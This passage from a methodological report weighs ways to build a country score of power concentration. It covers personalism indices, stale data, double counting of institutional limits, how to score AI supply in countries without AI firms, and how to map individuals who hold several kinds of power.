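(θ + 2.5) / 5.5

The average elected leader, with a θ of 0, would get 0.45. The average dictatorship scores about 0.37 on its own index, which already runs from 0 to 1. The average elected leader would therefore wrongly appear more dominant than the average dictator.

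Ranking leaders only within their own group avoids this absurdity. A president could be in the top tenth of elected leaders, for example, without any claim about how he compares with dictators. But when a country changed groups, as Venezuela did in 2005, its scores from before and after the change could not be compared, and the years around such a change are some of the most important to measure.

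Another option is to link the scales, as testing companies do when they put some of the same questions in two different exams. The existing indices have little in common to link. Both record whether the leader created a party, but one counts parties that a dictator creates after seizing power, and the other counts parties that first brought a leader to office. Researchers would have to write new questions, such as whether the leader's relatives run the security services, and answer them for both dictators and elected leaders. This would probably give the best results, but it would be slow, and questions about soldiers might have the same answer for most elected leaders.

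In *Personnel Management, Institutional Engineering, and Coercion*, Richter, Llanos and colleagues (2025) define how leaders gain personal power. Their definition could help because it does not depend on the type of regime, but they have not yet used it to score every country.

A researcher could instead use one index for every regime. Marquez's *An index of personal power* combines eight measures that cover both democracies and dictatorships. Marquez divides several of the continuous measures into 20 intervals for "entirely arbitrary reasons", according to the documentation. A more serious problem for a country score is that half of the measures concern legislatures, courts, other formal limits on the leader or corruption in the executive.

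### Data that end years ago

Some of the best measures of personal rule are also the oldest.

| Measure | Countries covered | Last year of data |
|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and Sumner | Dictatorships | 2008 |
| Geddes–Wright–Frantz yearly index | Dictatorships | 2010 |
| Marquez | Both | 2015 |
| Frantz and colleagues | Democracies | 2020 |
| International IDEA | Both | 2025 |
| V-Dem | Both | 2025 |

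Treating the last available score as current takes no extra work, but the score would often describe a former leader. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda found that dictators stayed in office for 8.8 years on average, with a median of five. A score from 2010 is therefore probably useless for most dictatorships in 2026. Democracies can change quickly too. The American score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index fell by 24 per cent in a single year, moving the country from 20th place to 51st.

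If a researcher carries an old score forward, the stated uncertainty should grow with each year. For a personalism score that is sixteen years old and predates the current ruler, the uncertainty range might cover most of the scale. International IDEA publishes uncertainty estimates with its scores so that users can judge whether a difference between countries is real.

Switching to V-Dem solves the problem of old data. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* describes data on 202 countries and territories up to 2025. But V-Dem's index of presidentialism is mostly about courts, legislatures and watchdogs, not guards and purges, so the newer data would measure something different.

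Researchers could also answer the old questions for current leaders. To check that they are applying the same standards, they should first score some leaders from before 2010 without looking at the original answers. Scoring 30 countries this way seems feasible, but a yearly update for the whole world would need permanent funding.

Automating the scoring would be much cheaper. An online data explorer, also titled *Personalism in Dictatorships*, presents scores for 497 leaders of 123 countries. A program generated the scores from constitutions, Wikipedia and the related database Wikidata. They are based on 11 indicators, including whether the constitution lacks term limits and whether at least two of the leader's relatives held government positions.

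Seven of the 11 items concern a personality cult, such as statues and birthday holidays. A statue may be a sign of dominance, but it doesn't show who commands the garrison in the capital. The program also treats a lack of Wikidata entries as a no, so an obscure dictator can look less personalist than a famous one because fewer volunteers have written about him. It gives a leader a yes for appearing on banknotes if his surname appears near words such as "banknote" in an article about the currency, so Kim Jong-un could get a yes because of his grandfather's portrait. Automation might be a good way to find cases for a human to check, but it can't yet replace the old index.

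### Counting the same limits twice

A country score would probably include a separate measure of how well courts and legislatures restrain the leader. If its measure of personal rule also used ratings of courts and legislatures, a weak supreme court would lower the country's score twice. This is a danger with V-Dem's index of presidentialism, Polity's rating of limits on the executive and Marquez's combined index.

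Leaving out personal rule and keeping only the institutional limits would remove the overlap, but it would also remove information about generals and party bosses. Wright's results suggest that the usual democracy scores would not replace that information.

A better option is to keep both and choose a measure of personal rule built from different components. The Geddes–Wright–Frantz yearly index and the index for democracies by Frantz and colleagues qualify, but their data end in 2010 and 2020, respectively, so using either one to avoid double counting makes the problem of old data worse.

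A researcher could also correct for the overlap statistically, by estimating how much personalism each country's institutional limits would predict and keeping only the difference between the measured and predicted levels. But if a dictator had subdued both the courts and the army, the correction would remove much of his control over the army from the score, because weak courts would already have predicted it. Giving each overlapping measure less weight is simpler and easier to explain, though the size of the reduction would be arbitrary.

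### Countries without AI firms

Most countries have no company that builds advanced AI models, so anyone building a country score has to decide what to enter for AI in those countries. Suppose a country scores 60 out of 100 for both personal rule and media concentration, where higher numbers mean more concentration. With equal weights, entering 0 for AI gives an average of 40, while leaving AI out gives 60.

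| What the researcher does | AI entry | Average | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the entry blank | None | 60 | Assumes that AI is as concentrated as everything else |
| Uses the HHI of domestic AI firms | 0 | 40 | Makes complete dependence on foreign firms look safe |
| Treats dependence as total concentration | 100 | 73 | Exaggerates the danger where the state hardly uses AI |
| Uses the shares of firms that supply the state | 58 | 59 | Needs purchasing records that many governments keep secret |

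The last row uses the HHI of 5,800 from the earlier example of a government with two AI suppliers. CORDA leaves missing indicators out of a country's average without penalising the country. This is reasonable when data are missing by accident, but not when a country has no AI industry to measure.

Using the state's suppliers makes the most sense. If the army and ministries barely use AI, then AI is not yet a necessary resource, and the covering calculation should leave it out. In the first invented country, this would reduce the smallest group from nine to six. The plotters would have three fewer people to persuade, so the reduction is justified even though it may look like a penalty for having less technology.

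### Finding people who hold several kinds of power

The covering calculation needs a list naming who controls what, and there appears to be no such dataset for many countries. The closest existing measures track overlap within the state, such as Gandhi and Sumner's count of a ruler's posts, which Blattman and colleagues used. Separate lists of billionaires, media owners and technology shareholders exist, but somebody would have to match the names across them.

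Matching the largest owners is fairly easy where companies publish their accounts. In the United States, it would show that Elon Musk controls both X and xAI's chips, and that Mark Zuckerberg controls both Facebook and Meta's chips. It would be much harder in a country where a president's cousin secretly owns a television network. A register built from public records would therefore tend to miss the most overlap in secretive countries and make them look safer than they are.

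A researcher without names could report the range of results between no overlap and the greatest overlap that the shares allow. That range would be accurate, but it couldn't be used to rank the two invented countries because it would be three to nine for both.

It is also unclear whether relatives should count as one person or several. Counting Larry Ellison of Oracle and his son David, whose company controls CBS, as one person assumes they would agree about a plot, while counting them as two assumes one might refuse. Calculating the group's size both ways would be sensible.

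The same difficulty arises with owners who depend on a leader, as Russia's oligarchs came to depend on Putin. The leader may not need to persuade them separately, but they should count as separate people in a coup against him, because the plotters would have to recruit them. Both scores can therefore use the same list of people, but a researcher would have to judge each owner's independence from the leader before calculating how many people he needs for a takeover.
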